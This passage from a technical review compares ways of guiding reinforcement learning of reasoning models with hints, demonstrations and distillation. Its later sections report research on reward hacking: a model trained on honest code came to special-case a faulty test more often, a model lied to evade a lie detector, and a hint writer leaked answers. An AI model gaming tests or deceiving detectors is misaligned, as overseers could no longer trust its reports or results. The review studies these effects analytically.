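Two other models of the same size provide weak evidence that training with hints makes a model better at using them. QuestA, trained with partial solutions in the prompt, gained 3.8 points from Yu and colleagues' hints at test time. JustRL, trained with a simple recipe without hints, gained only 1.2. The evidence is weak because the two models also differ in other ways.

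The hinted benchmark scores also overstate the benefit of the hints. Yu and colleagues chose the knowledge points for each benchmark problem by testing which set produced the highest accuracy on that same problem. A user with a new problem can't do this. The unhinted scores don't have this flaw, but they reflect the effects of reinforcement learning in general as well as those of the hints. *KnowRL* compares its results with those from other published models and from hints selected in other ways, but not with those from the same training run without hints.

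Choosing the hints took a lot of work because they interact. In roughly half of the cases Yu and colleagues examined, removing several knowledge points together gave lower accuracy than removing them one at a time would suggest. They therefore measured accuracy with no knowledge points, with all of them, with each one left out, and with some further combinations, using 256 attempts for each measurement. With about six knowledge points per problem, this required at least 2,000 attempts per problem before training began, close to the 2,995 that rollout scaling would need for a 95% chance of one success at p = 0.001. Training then took 13 days on 64 H100 processors, or about 20,000 processor-hours.

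*The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) found more limited generalisation from training with hints. It compared ordinary GRPO with two versions that added hints to the training prompts, either pseudocode or the name of the key algorithmic idea. For a fair comparison, it evaluated each model at the point where it had memorised the training problems to the same degree. Models trained with hints reached that point faster. They then did about as well as the unhinted model on close variants of the training problems, such as the same task in a different story, but worse on distant ones.

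This seems to contradict SAGE's gains outside mathematics, but Liao and colleagues compared methods after the same number of training steps, not at equal memorisation. Comparing models at equal memorisation removes the main advantage of hints, which is speed, and the hinted models will have had less practice by then. The comparison at equal steps matters more to a developer with a fixed budget, but the result at equal memorisation matters to one worried about copied solutions, because it suggests that hints may tie what the model learns more closely to the problems it practised on.

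### Taking the hints away gradually

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter*, remove hints gradually on a fixed schedule. A stronger model splits each reference solution into pieces and scores each piece for its novelty, its difficulty and how much of the rest depends on it. The hardest problems start with the most pieces as hints, moderately hard ones with half as many, and easy ones with none. After a set number of visits to a problem, the schedule drops its least valuable piece. For example, a problem that starts with four pieces and loses one every five visits has no hints left after 20 visits, and the model must then solve it alone.

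With this method, called PieceHint, OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B's score on six benchmarks rose from 55.5% to 62.6%. That gain is measured from the model before reinforcement learning, so it includes whatever reinforcement learning would have achieved without hints. Fang and colleagues also removed problems that the model never solved in trial attempts, so PieceHint did not have to end the stall on the hardest problems.

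A schedule based on visits removes hints whether or not the model is ready. If the model still can't solve a problem after 20 visits, it goes back to producing groups of eight wrong answers. SAGE instead starts every visit with unhinted attempts and leaves out the hint for that visit if any of them succeeds. This test is lenient, since a model with a success rate of 0.1 passes it 57% of the time, but a model that fails it gets the hint back. The drawback is that a problem the model never learns to solve alone will keep its hint until training ends.

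It is unclear whether withdrawing hints during training matters much for hard problems. SAGE-Light never lowers a hint level, and it scored only 0.4 to 1.1 points below SAGE. In a stricter test, Liao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 4,500 problems for which training had never produced a correct attempt, with a hint of one fixed level in every prompt. After 200 steps, the model scored 56.4% to 57.1% on the benchmarks without hints, depending on the hint level used in training, compared with 54.1% after training without hints and 53.3% before any training. Removing the hint all at once at test time therefore did not erase the gain.

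Some of that gain may come from the model learning to write shorter responses rather than from the content of the hints. To save computation, Liao and colleagues limited responses in this test to 2,048 tokens. The same untrained model scored 65.8% with about four times as many tokens, so the limit lowered its score by more than twelve points. Any training run with regular rewards could teach the model to finish sooner, but the unhinted run had very few rewards.

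These results fit those of Chen and colleagues if the effect of hints depends on which problems get them. Constant hints helped on problems the model had never solved but hurt when every problem had one.

### Hint reliance and what it guarantees

Xia and colleagues try to predict which hints will produce gains that remain after the hint is removed. Their method, HiLL, measures hint reliance, or how much the hint raises the log-probability of a correct solution. They average this over the correct solutions the model writes with the hint, and prove that the average, ρ, gives a lower bound on the success rate without the hint.

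The proof splits a solution's probability in two. With the hint, the probability of a correct solution is p_h times its share among all correct hinted solutions. Without the hint, it is p times its share among all correct unhinted ones. Taking the logarithm of the ratio and averaging gives

ρ = log(p_h / p) + D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the hint changes which correct solutions the model prefers. D is never negative, so ρ is at least log(p_h / p), and therefore

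p ≥ p_h · exp(−ρ)

Suppose the model succeeds half the time with a hint (p_h = 0.5). If ρ is 2, its success rate without the hint must be at least 0.068, so at least 43% of groups of eight unhinted attempts would be mixed. If ρ is 6, those minimums fall to 0.0012 and 1%.

A high ρ doesn't prove that the model fails without the hint, because D may account for most of it. SAGE introduces its hints with "Here is a hint to help you". Xia and colleagues noticed that this introduction led the model to begin sentences with "Given the hint", which it would be unlikely to write otherwise, and they left the introduction out because it raised reliance. The mathematics in those solutions may have been just as good.

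More importantly, the bound gives a minimum for the current model's p but doesn't show how the next update will change it. Xia and colleagues argue that training on solutions the model could plausibly have written unaided is more likely to improve its unaided performance. That is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

Under this bound, reliance must be high for any hint that makes a nearly impossible problem manageable, however well the hint teaches. If p is 0.001 and a hint raises the success rate to 0.3, then ρ must be at least log 300, or 5.7. If a hint gives the same success rate with a ρ of only 1, the model can already solve the problem unaided at least 11% of the time.

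### A hint writer with a reward of its own

HiLL trains a second model to write the hints. When all eight attempts at a problem fail, this hint writer receives the problem, one of the failed attempts and the reference solution, and writes four hints. The first model, which Xia and colleagues call the reasoner, makes eight attempts with each. Every valid hint earns

R = s(p_h) · exp(−ρ̂ / T)

where s(p_h) is the chance that a group is mixed, ρ̂ is a version of hint reliance (counted as zero if negative), and T is 0.3. Invalid hints, which include those that leak the answer, get −0.2. The attempts made with the best hint replace the failed group, and GRPO updates both models.

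Xia and colleagues also trained the hint writer without the second factor, the transfer weight, so that it earned reward only for producing mixed groups. Hint reliance then rose steadily during training. The hint writer learned to do the difficult part of the problem, because that was the surest way to get some correct answers. In one example, it set up coordinates and equations in 108 words, while the version trained with the transfer weight used 18 words to suggest introducing a parameter and then eliminating it. The success rate was 0.38 with the longer hint and 0.13 with the shorter one.

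| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| SAGE | 23.9% | 42.3% |
| HiLL without the transfer weight | 23.7% | 42.7% |
| HiLL | 24.6% | 44.2% |

The trained hint writer was hardly better than SAGE's self-written hints until the transfer weight was added, which raised accuracy by 0.9 and 1.5 points. The last two rows make the best comparison, because Xia and colleagues copied the first two from Liao and colleagues' paper instead of rerunning them. Xia and colleagues also chose the best checkpoint by its score on the benchmarks. Each HiLL training step took about 3.8 times as long as a GRPO step with Llama and 2.6 times as long with Qwen.

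The ablation supports a qualified version of premise 4, that gains survive better when the hints contribute less to the solution. It also complicates premise 2. The reasoner's reward is unchanged, as that premise requires, but the system now includes an added reward term for the hint writer. A mixed group is only a proxy for a useful lesson, and rewarding it alone had the result expected from premise 1.

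The transfer weight is a proxy too. Xia and colleagues divide each solution's reliance by its length in tokens, so that length alone doesn't make a solution look more reliant. The bound doesn't hold for this averaged version. For example, a solution of 1,000 tokens with a total reliance of 6 has an average reliance of 0.006. When p_h is 0.5, putting that average into the bound would give a floor of 0.497, but the true floor is 0.0012. The transfer weight is exp(−0.006/0.3), or 0.98, so it barely penalizes the hint, even though the hint makes the solution about 400 times more probable.

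Averaging can also understate reliance on a hint that gives away the final number, because such a hint may change the probability of only one token, while a hint that sets up new algebra changes many. If the final number becomes 1,000 times more probable and the probabilities of the other 999 tokens stay the same, the average reliance is 0.007 and the transfer weight is again 0.98.

One hint that Xia and colleagues present as an example of a high-level strategy looks like such a leak. The problem asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides AB = 33 and CD = 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. The hint mentions a triangle with sides 14, 12 and 10 and a result "just above 25".

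The answer is easy to check. Let AD be 14 and BC be 10. A line through D parallel to BC meets AB at a distance of 33 − 21 = 12 from A, which gives the triangle in the hint. Its angle at A satisfies

cos A = (14² + 12² − 10²) / (2 · 14 · 12) = 240/336 = 5/7

The diagonal BD is then

BD² = 33² + 14² − 2 · 33 · 14 · 5/7 = 1089 + 196 − 660 = 625

so BD is exactly 25. The other diagonal is about 32.5.

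The hint gives away the answer, with a small error. It breaks two of HiLL's rules, since the instructions forbid specific numerical values and hints that leak the answer should count as invalid. The reasoner solved the problem in about one of eight attempts with this hint, so the leak did not make it easy. But a model that relied on the hint and guessed 25 would have earned the full outcome reward, and as the only success in its group, that guess would have received an advantage of +2.65. Xia and colleagues measured the hints' length and the number of mathematical expressions in them, and both fell with the transfer weight. Neither measure would catch a hint like this, which is short and contains no equation.

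## Training on hinted solutions as if no hint had been given

If the hint stays in the prompt during the update, training raises the chance of success with the hint, and any improvement without it is a by-product. A developer can aim at the unhinted success rate directly. The model still makes its attempts with the hint in the prompt, but the developer deletes the hint before the update, which then works on

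Σ A_i · log π(τ_i | q)

Training on hinted solutions with the hint removed from the prompt makes the model more likely to produce good solutions when given only the problem. The model can hardly learn to depend on the hint, because the training prompts never include it.

The drawback is that the data become off-policy. Training is on-policy when a model learns from its own attempts, made under the same conditions, and off-policy otherwise. Here the model wrote the solutions itself, but in response to a prompt that included a hint. Given only the problem, it might have written some of them once in a million attempts.

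### What the correction costs

The standard remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies each solution's contribution by a probability ratio:

w(τ) = π_θ(τ | q) / π_old(τ | q + h)

Here π_old is the model that sampled the solution, and π_θ is the model being updated. The two are identical when the update starts, so a solution with hint reliance ρ gets a weight of exp(−ρ). If the hint made the solution 100 times more probable, the weight is 0.01.

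With these weights, hinted samples give the same update on average as unhinted ones, provided every solution the model could produce without the hint is still possible with it. But the weights also remove much of the hint's benefit. Suppose the success rate is 0.001 without the hint and 0.3 with it. The weights of the correct hinted solutions then average 0.001/0.3, or 1/300. Three in ten attempts now contribute at 1/300 of full strength, which adds up to the same total as one in a thousand contributing at full strength. Leaving aside GRPO's rescaling of rewards, learning is steadier but on average no faster.

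In practice, developers compute the ratio separately for each token:

w_t = π_θ(y_t | q, y_<t) / π_old(y_t | q + h, y_<t)

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t the text before it. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens, and the hint makes three of them 10, 5 and 2 times as probable while leaving the rest unchanged. The weight of the whole solution would be 1/100. Token by token, 97 tokens keep a weight of 1 and the other three get 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The update therefore reinforces the routine algebra at full strength and the key step, which the hint supplied, much less.

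If a developer leaves out the ratio, the key step counts in full, but the update treats the solution as if the model had found it without the hint. A large update towards very improbable text can make training unstable.

### Guide-GRPO and Beacon

*Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (Nath, Lau and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method of this kind called Guide-GRPO. If all the unhinted attempts at a problem fail, the model makes a second group of attempts with hints that GPT-4o wrote from a reference solution. The update deletes the hints and applies the token-by-token ratio.

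Training became unstable when the researchers left the hint out of the ratio's denominator as well as its numerator. It also diverged after about 50 steps with GRPO's ordinary clipping, which limits the ratio to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, so they removed the clipping.

Nath and colleagues blame the divergence on clipping, which they say inflates the small ratios that hinted solutions produce. This explanation seems incomplete, because a clipped ratio is a constant and its token drops out of the update. At a ratio of 0.1, this happens only to tokens in wrong solutions. Perhaps training diverged because it kept raising the probability of unlikely tokens in correct solutions but no longer lowered it for those in wrong ones.

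The method also reshapes the weights to give more influence to improbable tokens. This partly undoes the correction, presumably because those tokens contain much of what the model learns from the hint.

The accuracies below are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks, all without hints. AIME 24 is a set of 30 competition problems.

| Model and context length | GRPO | Guide-GRPO | Gain on AIME 24 | Average gain on the other six |
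|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 4K tokens | 49.3% | 51.0% | +4.0 | +1.3 |
| 7 billion parameters, 8K tokens | 49.3% | 49.6% | −10.0 | +2.0 |
| 32 billion parameters, 8K tokens | 52.9% | 56.3% | +12.7 | +1.8 |

The overall gains vary a lot, mostly because of AIME 24. On the other six benchmarks, Guide-GRPO leads by a fairly consistent one to two points. Some of the lead may come from extra computation, because Guide-GRPO sampled a second group whenever the first one failed.

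Giving a hint on every problem was far worse. The smaller model scored 41.0%, compared with 38.4% before training and 49.3% after ordinary GRPO, so constant hints removed most of the benefit of reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues also tried giving every problem a hint and saw a smaller loss.

Nath and colleagues also prove that, for small updates and hints that help on average, Guide-GRPO improves faster than GRPO. The extra improvement on a problem is proportional to

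p · (1 − p)^k · Ā

where k is the number of unhinted attempts and Ā the average advantage of the hinted ones. With k = 8 and a fixed Ā, this is largest when p is 1/9. At a success rate of 0.001, it is only about 2% of that maximum. The proof treats each problem as if it had a single correct solution, so these figures are rough, but they fit the earlier calculation. With a correction for the missing hint, learning is slow on the problems that need hints most.

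*Beacon* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a model that answers questions about images and can write code to crop, rotate or measure them. When all eight of the model's attempts at a problem fail, the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro tries it. If Gemini's answer is correct, Gemini turns its solution into a numbered list of steps and expected findings, leaving out the answer. The model then makes eight new attempts with this list and is trained on them with the list removed. About 40% of the groups in which all eight attempts had failed became useful for training.

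Beacon combines hints with added reward terms, including a small one for format and one that favours answers without code when the model can manage without it. Over 13 benchmarks, adding the hints to GRPO raised average accuracy from 57.1% to 57.6%. Adding the term that favours code-free answers, without the hints, raised it to 57.8%, and adding both raised it to 59.0%.

### Why SAGE's result points the other way

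SAGE keeps the hint in the update, and Liao and colleagues tested what happens without it. They reused the 4,500 problems that Qwen3-4B had never solved in training:

| Training | Average accuracy without hints |
|---|---|
| No hints | 54.1% |
| SAGE, hint deleted before the update | 56.5% |
| Hint always at level 2, kept in the update | 58.3% |
| SAGE, hint kept in the update | 59.2% |

Deleting the hint was meant to improve accuracy without hints, but it lowered that accuracy by 2.7 points, about half of SAGE's lead over training without hints. The run with deletion still beat unhinted training by 2.4 points.

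This seems to contradict the results for Guide-GRPO and Beacon, but the methods differ in important ways:

| | SAGE's test of deletion | Guide-GRPO | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction for the missing hint | None in the formula | Token ratio, reshaped | Token ratio |
| Clipping | Not specified for this test | Removed | Kept |
| Attempts compared with one another | Hinted only | Hinted and unhinted | Hinted only |
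| Hint writer | The model itself | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

As Liao and colleagues write it, their test simply replaces log π(τ | q + h) with log π(τ | q). Nath and colleagues also had trouble when they didn't account for the hint in the ratio, so both groups found that deleting the hint without a correction works poorly. Whether deleting it with a correction works better than keeping it remains open. The gains for Guide-GRPO and Beacon don't settle this, because they come from comparisons with training that used no hints.

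The comparison group also affects the risk from copied answers. Suppose a hint reveals the answer and all eight hinted attempts copy it. SAGE compares hinted attempts only with each other, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the copying. Guide-GRPO compares them with the eight unhinted failures, so each copied answer gets an advantage of +1. The update then teaches the model to state that answer when it sees the problem without the hint. The model would appear to solve the training problem unaided, although it had only memorised the answer.

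GPT-4o was told not to give calculations that would bypass the model's own reasoning, so such leaks may be uncommon. But HiLL had similar rules, and one of its published hints nearly revealed the length of a diagonal.

### A model that teaches itself

On-policy self-distillation trains a model on its own unhinted attempts instead of on hinted solutions. One copy of the model, the student, attempts the problem without a hint. A second copy, the teacher, receives that attempt together with privileged information, such as a reference solution. At each point in the attempt, the teacher computes probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them.

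*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) credits the method to Hübotter et al. (2026) and Zhao et al. (2026). It attributes the method's popularity to the fact that the student gets feedback on every token, needs no larger model as its teacher, and learns from situations it gets into itself. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) describes the standard teacher as a frozen copy of the student that is given the complete reference solution.

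*Leaky Students* (2026) gives one form of the training loss at position t:

L_t = D_KL( π_T(· | q, r, y_<t) ‖ π_θ(· | q, y_<t) )

Here π_T is the teacher, r is the reference answer, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are the same. The student generated the text y_<t, so it needs no correction for a different prompt. The reference answer affects the student only through the teacher's probabilities.

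| Design | Who writes the attempt | What the update makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Hint kept | The model with the hint | The solution, given the problem and the hint |
| Hint deleted | The model with the hint | The solution, given the problem |
| Self-distillation | The model without the hint | The teacher's next token, given the problem |

Giving a teacher more information does not always make it teach better. *PAST* (2026) proves this with a student model that writes a string of T zeros and ones at random and succeeds if all of them are the same. For T = 10, it succeeds on average once in 512 attempts. The teacher sees the student's whole attempt and recommends its last digit at every position. If the teacher wrote the string itself, it would always succeed. But the student can't know its last digit in advance, and over many attempts the teacher recommends zero and one equally often.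 The student already writes each half the time, so it learns nothing.

The information in this example changes from one attempt to the next, but a reference solution is the same every time, so the student can memorise what the teacher recommends. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, ranks privileged information by this risk, which grows the more the information presupposes the solution. The review attributes any harm to the kind of information rather than to self-distillation itself.

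One likely harm is that the student stops expressing doubt. A teacher that has the solution "has nothing left to deliberate about", according to the review. Suppose that at some point the student would write "so" 80% of the time and "wait" 20% of the time. The teacher, whose solution confirms that the last step was right, gives 99% and 1%. The divergence is then about 0.18, and the student can bring it to zero only by writing "wait" 1% of the time too. That is fine when the last step was right, but on a new problem the student has no solution to confirm the step, and it may have lost the habit of checking.

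If a developer deletes the hint from the update, or distils from a teacher that sees it, the student may also learn to mention a hint that isn't there. SAGE's wording, for example, encouraged the phrase "Given the hint", which makes sense only if the hint stays in the update. A developer could filter out that phrase, but it would be harder to detect a solution that uses a fact from the hint without deriving it.

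### Honest programs that taught test-gaming

An experiment from August 2025 shows that a model can pick up worse habits even if every solution in its training data is honest. GPT-4o-mini had to write short programs, and its prompt included several test cases, one of them wrong. An honest program fails the wrong test, so the model can pass every test only by gaming them with a special case for the wrong one.

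The researchers sampled solutions with an extra instruction to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, and the model gamed the tests in 28% of them. They then selected honest solutions from ten attempts per problem and removed any remaining gamed ones, using a language model judge and their own inspection. They trained GPT-4o-mini on the resulting 146 examples with the extra instruction removed, as if it had written honest programs in response to an ordinary prompt.

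On new problems of the same kind, the trained model gamed the tests significantly more often than before. When the researchers trained it on the same solutions with the instruction left in, it gamed them less often. The solutions were identical in both runs, so deleting the instruction caused the difference.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the programs. Half of the examples mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In one example, the model had to write a function that returns the largest of three numbers, but the faulty test expected the first number. The model reasoned that it should return the first number in some cases to satisfy the test, but then wrote an ordinary maximum function. The filter checked only the program, so this example counted as honest, and training also reinforced its reasoning.

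Such examples were a minority. In a random sample of ten, the researchers called two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

### Rival explanations and objections

The deleted instruction may also have influenced the model in a less visible way. Earlier research found that a model trained on another model's output can acquire that model's traits from subtle statistical patterns, even when the text seems unrelated to those traits. This "subliminal learning" works best when the two are versions of the same model. To test for it, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions.

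GPT-4o also gamed the tests more often afterwards. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, whose rates were already high, gamed them less. But all the models gamed the tests more after training without the instruction than after training with it. The researchers concluded that subliminal learning could not fully explain the effect, though it may have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

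A reader of the study proposed an explanation that fits the fall for the GPT-4.1 models. Training on these examples teaches a model both to think about gaming tests and to write an honest program in the end. The first lesson may matter more for a model that rarely games tests, but a model that already games them often has little left to learn from it, so the second lesson has the larger effect.

Readers also raised several objections:

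- Filtering might have favoured problems where gaming was difficult, leaving examples that discussed gaming but couldn't easily do it. Choosing from ten attempts reduces this problem, since it often supplied an honest solution even where gaming was common, but may not remove it.
- The judge might have missed some gamed solutions. The researchers did find two or three by hand and removed them. They had also seen the effect first in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was necessary.
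- The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning. Training on the programs alone, or on rewritten reasoning, would test it directly, and the researchers agreed that both would be valuable.
- The researchers noted that honest examples without the instruction produced nearly as much gaming as gamed examples with it. One reader called this comparison misleading, because a model trained with the instruction may learn to game tests only when told to.

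The last objection weakens a striking comparison but not the main result. However, the experiment used ordinary training on selected examples, not reinforcement learning. With GRPO and the same perfect labels, the model would keep making new attempts, and those that gamed the tests would get negative advantages, which might stop the behavior from spreading. The researchers thought that deleted instructions were almost certainly not why leading models hack rewards.

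Even so, the result is a serious problem for premise 3, that guidance adds nothing new to exploit. No gamed solution earned a reward in this experiment, but the model still gamed the tests more afterwards. Correct labels therefore don't guarantee that a model learns only the rewarded behaviour.

### Deleting an instruction to behave well

Some of the same researchers then reversed the procedure. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) sampled responses with a prompt that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained the model on them with a more permissive prompt. For example, the model might write a response when told to be honest and then learn from it as if the prompt had told it to lie. They hoped this would teach the model to resist misbehaviour even when the prompt allowed it.

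In one experiment, a judge rewarded GPT-4.1-mini for meeting a crude measure, such as using certain keywords. When sampling and updating used the same prompt, training made the model exploit the measure more, whether the prompt encouraged this, discouraged it or didn't mention it. When the update used a more permissive prompt than sampling did, the model exploited the measure less than before training. A general invitation to overfit to the criteria worked better than a description of the particular trick, so a developer may not need to predict exactly how a model will cheat.

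Another experiment used GRPO, which makes it more relevant to guidance. Its reward model was trained on labels from a lie detector that caught 70% of lies. Undetected lies scored highest, at 2, while true statements scored 1 and detected lies −1. Azarbal and colleagues tried four contrasts between the prompt used to generate responses and the prompt used for the update. All four gave a higher true reward, which counts deceptive responses as zero, than training with one prompt throughout. In one, the model wrote its responses with an instruction to be honest, which the researchers deleted before the update.

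Recontextualized training can reduce deception less than ordinary training does when the reward is already good. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training cut the rate of deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualized training cut it only to 6.0%. With the weaker detector, but not the stronger one, recontextualized training also left the model somewhat worse at following instructions than ordinary training did, possibly because the model kept learning from responses that didn't follow their prompts. Azarbal and colleagues warn that the benefit might fade in longer runs, though they had not seen this happen.

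### What a mathematical hint could pass on

When a developer deletes part of a prompt before the update, the model learns to behave as if that part were still there, including in ways the verifier doesn't check. This applies whether the deleted part is an instruction to game tests or a hint to factor an equation. But the hint doesn't ask for misbehaviour, so there is no reason to expect that deleting it would make a model cheat.

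The main benefit of an ordinary hint is that the model may try factoring unprompted. But it may also learn to use one method without considering others, or to assert an intermediate result that the hint supplied. A verifier that checks only the final answer will accept both. Guide-GRPO, Beacon and SAGE mainly report accuracy, which wouldn't reveal these habits unless they led to wrong answers.

The risk is greater with hints that contain answers or discuss how the solution will be tested. A hint for a programming problem might warn the model about inputs that appear in the tests. The warning is useful, but it may lead the model to reason about the tests instead of the problem, much as GPT-4o-mini did. If the hint is kept in the prompt during the update, it explains why the solution discusses the tests, and the model may learn to reason this way only when given such a hint. For the same reason,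 the model might come to depend on hints to solve problems.

A developer who prefers to delete hints could use the mechanism deliberately by adding an instruction to write a general solution, then deleting both the hint and the instruction before training. The lie-detector experiment suggests this could work, though it involved no hints about how to solve a problem.

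## Demonstrations: copied habits and mismatched distributions

With a hint, the model still writes at least part of the solution itself. A demonstration comes from someone else, usually a stronger model, and developers use demonstrations in four ways:

- They train the model to reproduce whole solutions before reinforcement learning starts. This is supervised training.
- They put a teacher's solution into the GRPO group, next to the model's own rollouts.
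- They supply the opening of a solution and let the model write the rest.
- They let the model write everything, and reward each token according to how probable a teacher model finds it. This is on-policy distillation.

None of these four requires changing the reward function, so they all seem to satisfy premise 2. But an unchanged reward function matters little for supervised training and distillation, which don't use it at all.

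### The implied reward in supervised training

Supervised training raises log π(y* | q), the log-probability of a demonstrated solution y* to a problem q. Reinforcement learning samples solutions from the model and weights each by its reward. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, show that the supervised update is a special case of the second kind. Let the reward be

r(y) = 1/π(y | q) if y = y*, and 0 otherwise

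The average update over the model's own samples is then

Σ_y π(y | q) · r(y) · ∇ log π(y | q) = ∇ log π(y* | q)

where ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the model. Every term except the demonstrated solution vanishes, and in that one the probability cancels against the reward. *GFT* (2026) derives the same result.

If the model would write the demonstration once in a million attempts, supervised training implies a reward of a million for writing it and nothing for a correct solution that differs by a single word. An outcome reward would be 1 for any correct solution. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) points out that every token in the demonstration gets the same credit, so a needless detour counts as much as the key step.

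The two methods share an update but have different objectives. The average implied reward is π · (1/π) = 1 for every model. The derivation works only if 1/π stays fixed during each update, which is why *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) calls such a formula a gradient surrogate. Supervised training therefore doesn't add a reward that a model could increase by cheating, and it replaces the aim of being correct with the aim of matching a text.

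Wu and colleagues tested what the factor 1/π costs by cancelling it. They multiplied each token's contribution to the update by the token's probability, and trained on 100,000 mathematics demonstrations. The averages over five benchmarks include:

| Model | Before training | Supervised training | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
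| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, ordinary supervised training lowered the largest Qwen model's score from 6.7% to 2.5%, while the corrected version raised it to 8.6%. The correction makes a model learn least from the tokens to which it assigns the lowest probability. Its success suggests that ordinary supervised training gives too much weight to unfamiliar text.

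### A reward at every token

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the solution and the update reduces the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher. This is the same as maximizing the average of

Σ_t [log π_teacher(y_t | q, y_<t) − log π_student(y_t | q, y_<t)]

Each bracket acts as a reward for one token. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.05, the reward is log 10, or +2.3. If the teacher gives it 0.01 and the student 0.2, the reward is −3.0. The reward changes as the student changes, which adds an extra term to the update, but that term averages to zero, so the equivalence with reinforcement learning is exact here.

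This is a dense reward. It doesn't depend on the verifier, and eight wrong answers will usually get eight different totals, so distillation can end the stall. But it does this by favouring some wrong answers over others, like the risky added terms described in premise 1.

It is harder to exploit than summed step scores, though, because padding a solution can't build up a high total. At any point in a solution, the average of the bracket over the student's choices is at most zero, and it reaches zero only when student and teacher agree.

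A student that can't match its teacher might gain by stopping early. In a hypothetical case, the student loses an average of 0.02 per token over 1,000 tokens, for a total of −20. If the teacher would end the response at once with a probability of one in 3.3 million, a student that always ends it there gets −15, which is a smaller loss. A developer can avoid this by crediting each token with its own bracket alone, since stopping then incurs the full penalty and gets no credit for the later losses it avoids.

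The bigger concern is that distillation, unlike potential-based shaping, changes the best policy. The best student under distillation is a copy of the teacher, so if the teacher games 5% of its tests, the best student does too.

Premise 2 is therefore only literally true of supervised training and distillation. They leave the reward function unchanged, but they train the model to do something other than maximize it.

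### A teacher's solution in the group

The second use keeps the verifier involved. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, developed LUFFY, which puts one correct solution by DeepSeek-R1 in a group with seven of the model's own rollouts. It compares all eight rewards without dividing by the standard deviation:

| Own rollouts that are correct | Advantage of the demonstration | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
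|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | +0.875 | – | −0.125 |
| 3 of 7 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 of 7 | 0 | 0 | – |

The demonstration has the most influence when the model fails completely and none when the model always succeeds.

The usual importance ratio would divide the model's probability for each demonstrated token by DeepSeek-R1's. Yan and colleagues set DeepSeek-R1's probability to 1, which lets them use existing solutions without recomputing anything and avoids the mismatch between the two models' tokenizers. Each demonstrated token is then weighted by its probability under the model, as in Wu and colleagues' correction.

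In LUFFY, this weighting worked less well. Accuracy rose quickly but levelled off, ending about where ordinary reinforcement learning did. The model had reinforced the parts of each demonstration that it already found likely and neglected the unfamiliar parts, which may be the ones it most needs. Yan and colleagues call this "hacking" of the training objective. The outcome reward did not cause the problem, so this is another way guidance can fail without any change to the reward function.

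Their solution replaces each token's probability π in the objective with π/(π + 0.1). The weights on the tokens, before multiplying by the advantage, become:

| Token's probability | Supervised training | LUFFY without the change | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

A very unlikely token now counts eight times as much as before, but only a twelfth as much as in supervised training. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) reproduced LUFFY as a baseline, tried constants of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, and also chose 0.1.

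Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in several ways on the same problems:

| Training | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 15.4% |
| Supervised | 44.1% | 47.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 45.5% | 57.3% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 48.2% | 44.8% |
| LUFFY | 50.1% | 57.8% |

LUFFY's headline gains of 6.4 and 6.2 points are measured against other groups' published models. Compared with the paper's own reinforcement learning run, LUFFY gained 4.6 points in mathematics and 0.5 outside mathematics.

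The fourth row shows the harm from imitation most clearly. Supervised training before reinforcement learning added 2.7 points in mathematics but took away 12.5 points on the other tests. Yan and colleagues attribute such losses to the model rigidly copying the demonstrations, which also made its responses too long.

LUFFY also kept training from failing on a hard set of problems, where the rewards of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed to zero under ordinary reinforcement learning but rose steadily with demonstrations. Part of any such difference may come from the demonstrations themselves, because Liao and colleagues point out that a correct demonstration raises the training reward.

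### When imitation made models worse

Liao and colleagues got very different results when they tested both kinds of imitation against SAGE. The table gives the change in average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with the untrained model:

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | −9.6 | −14.6 | −24.3 |
| LUFFY | −3.1 | +3.9 | −5.2 |
| GRPO | +4.1 | +3.3 | +2.9 |

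Supervised training did the most damage to the strongest model. On two tests outside mathematics, that model lost another 25.0 points with LUFFY, slightly more than with supervised training.

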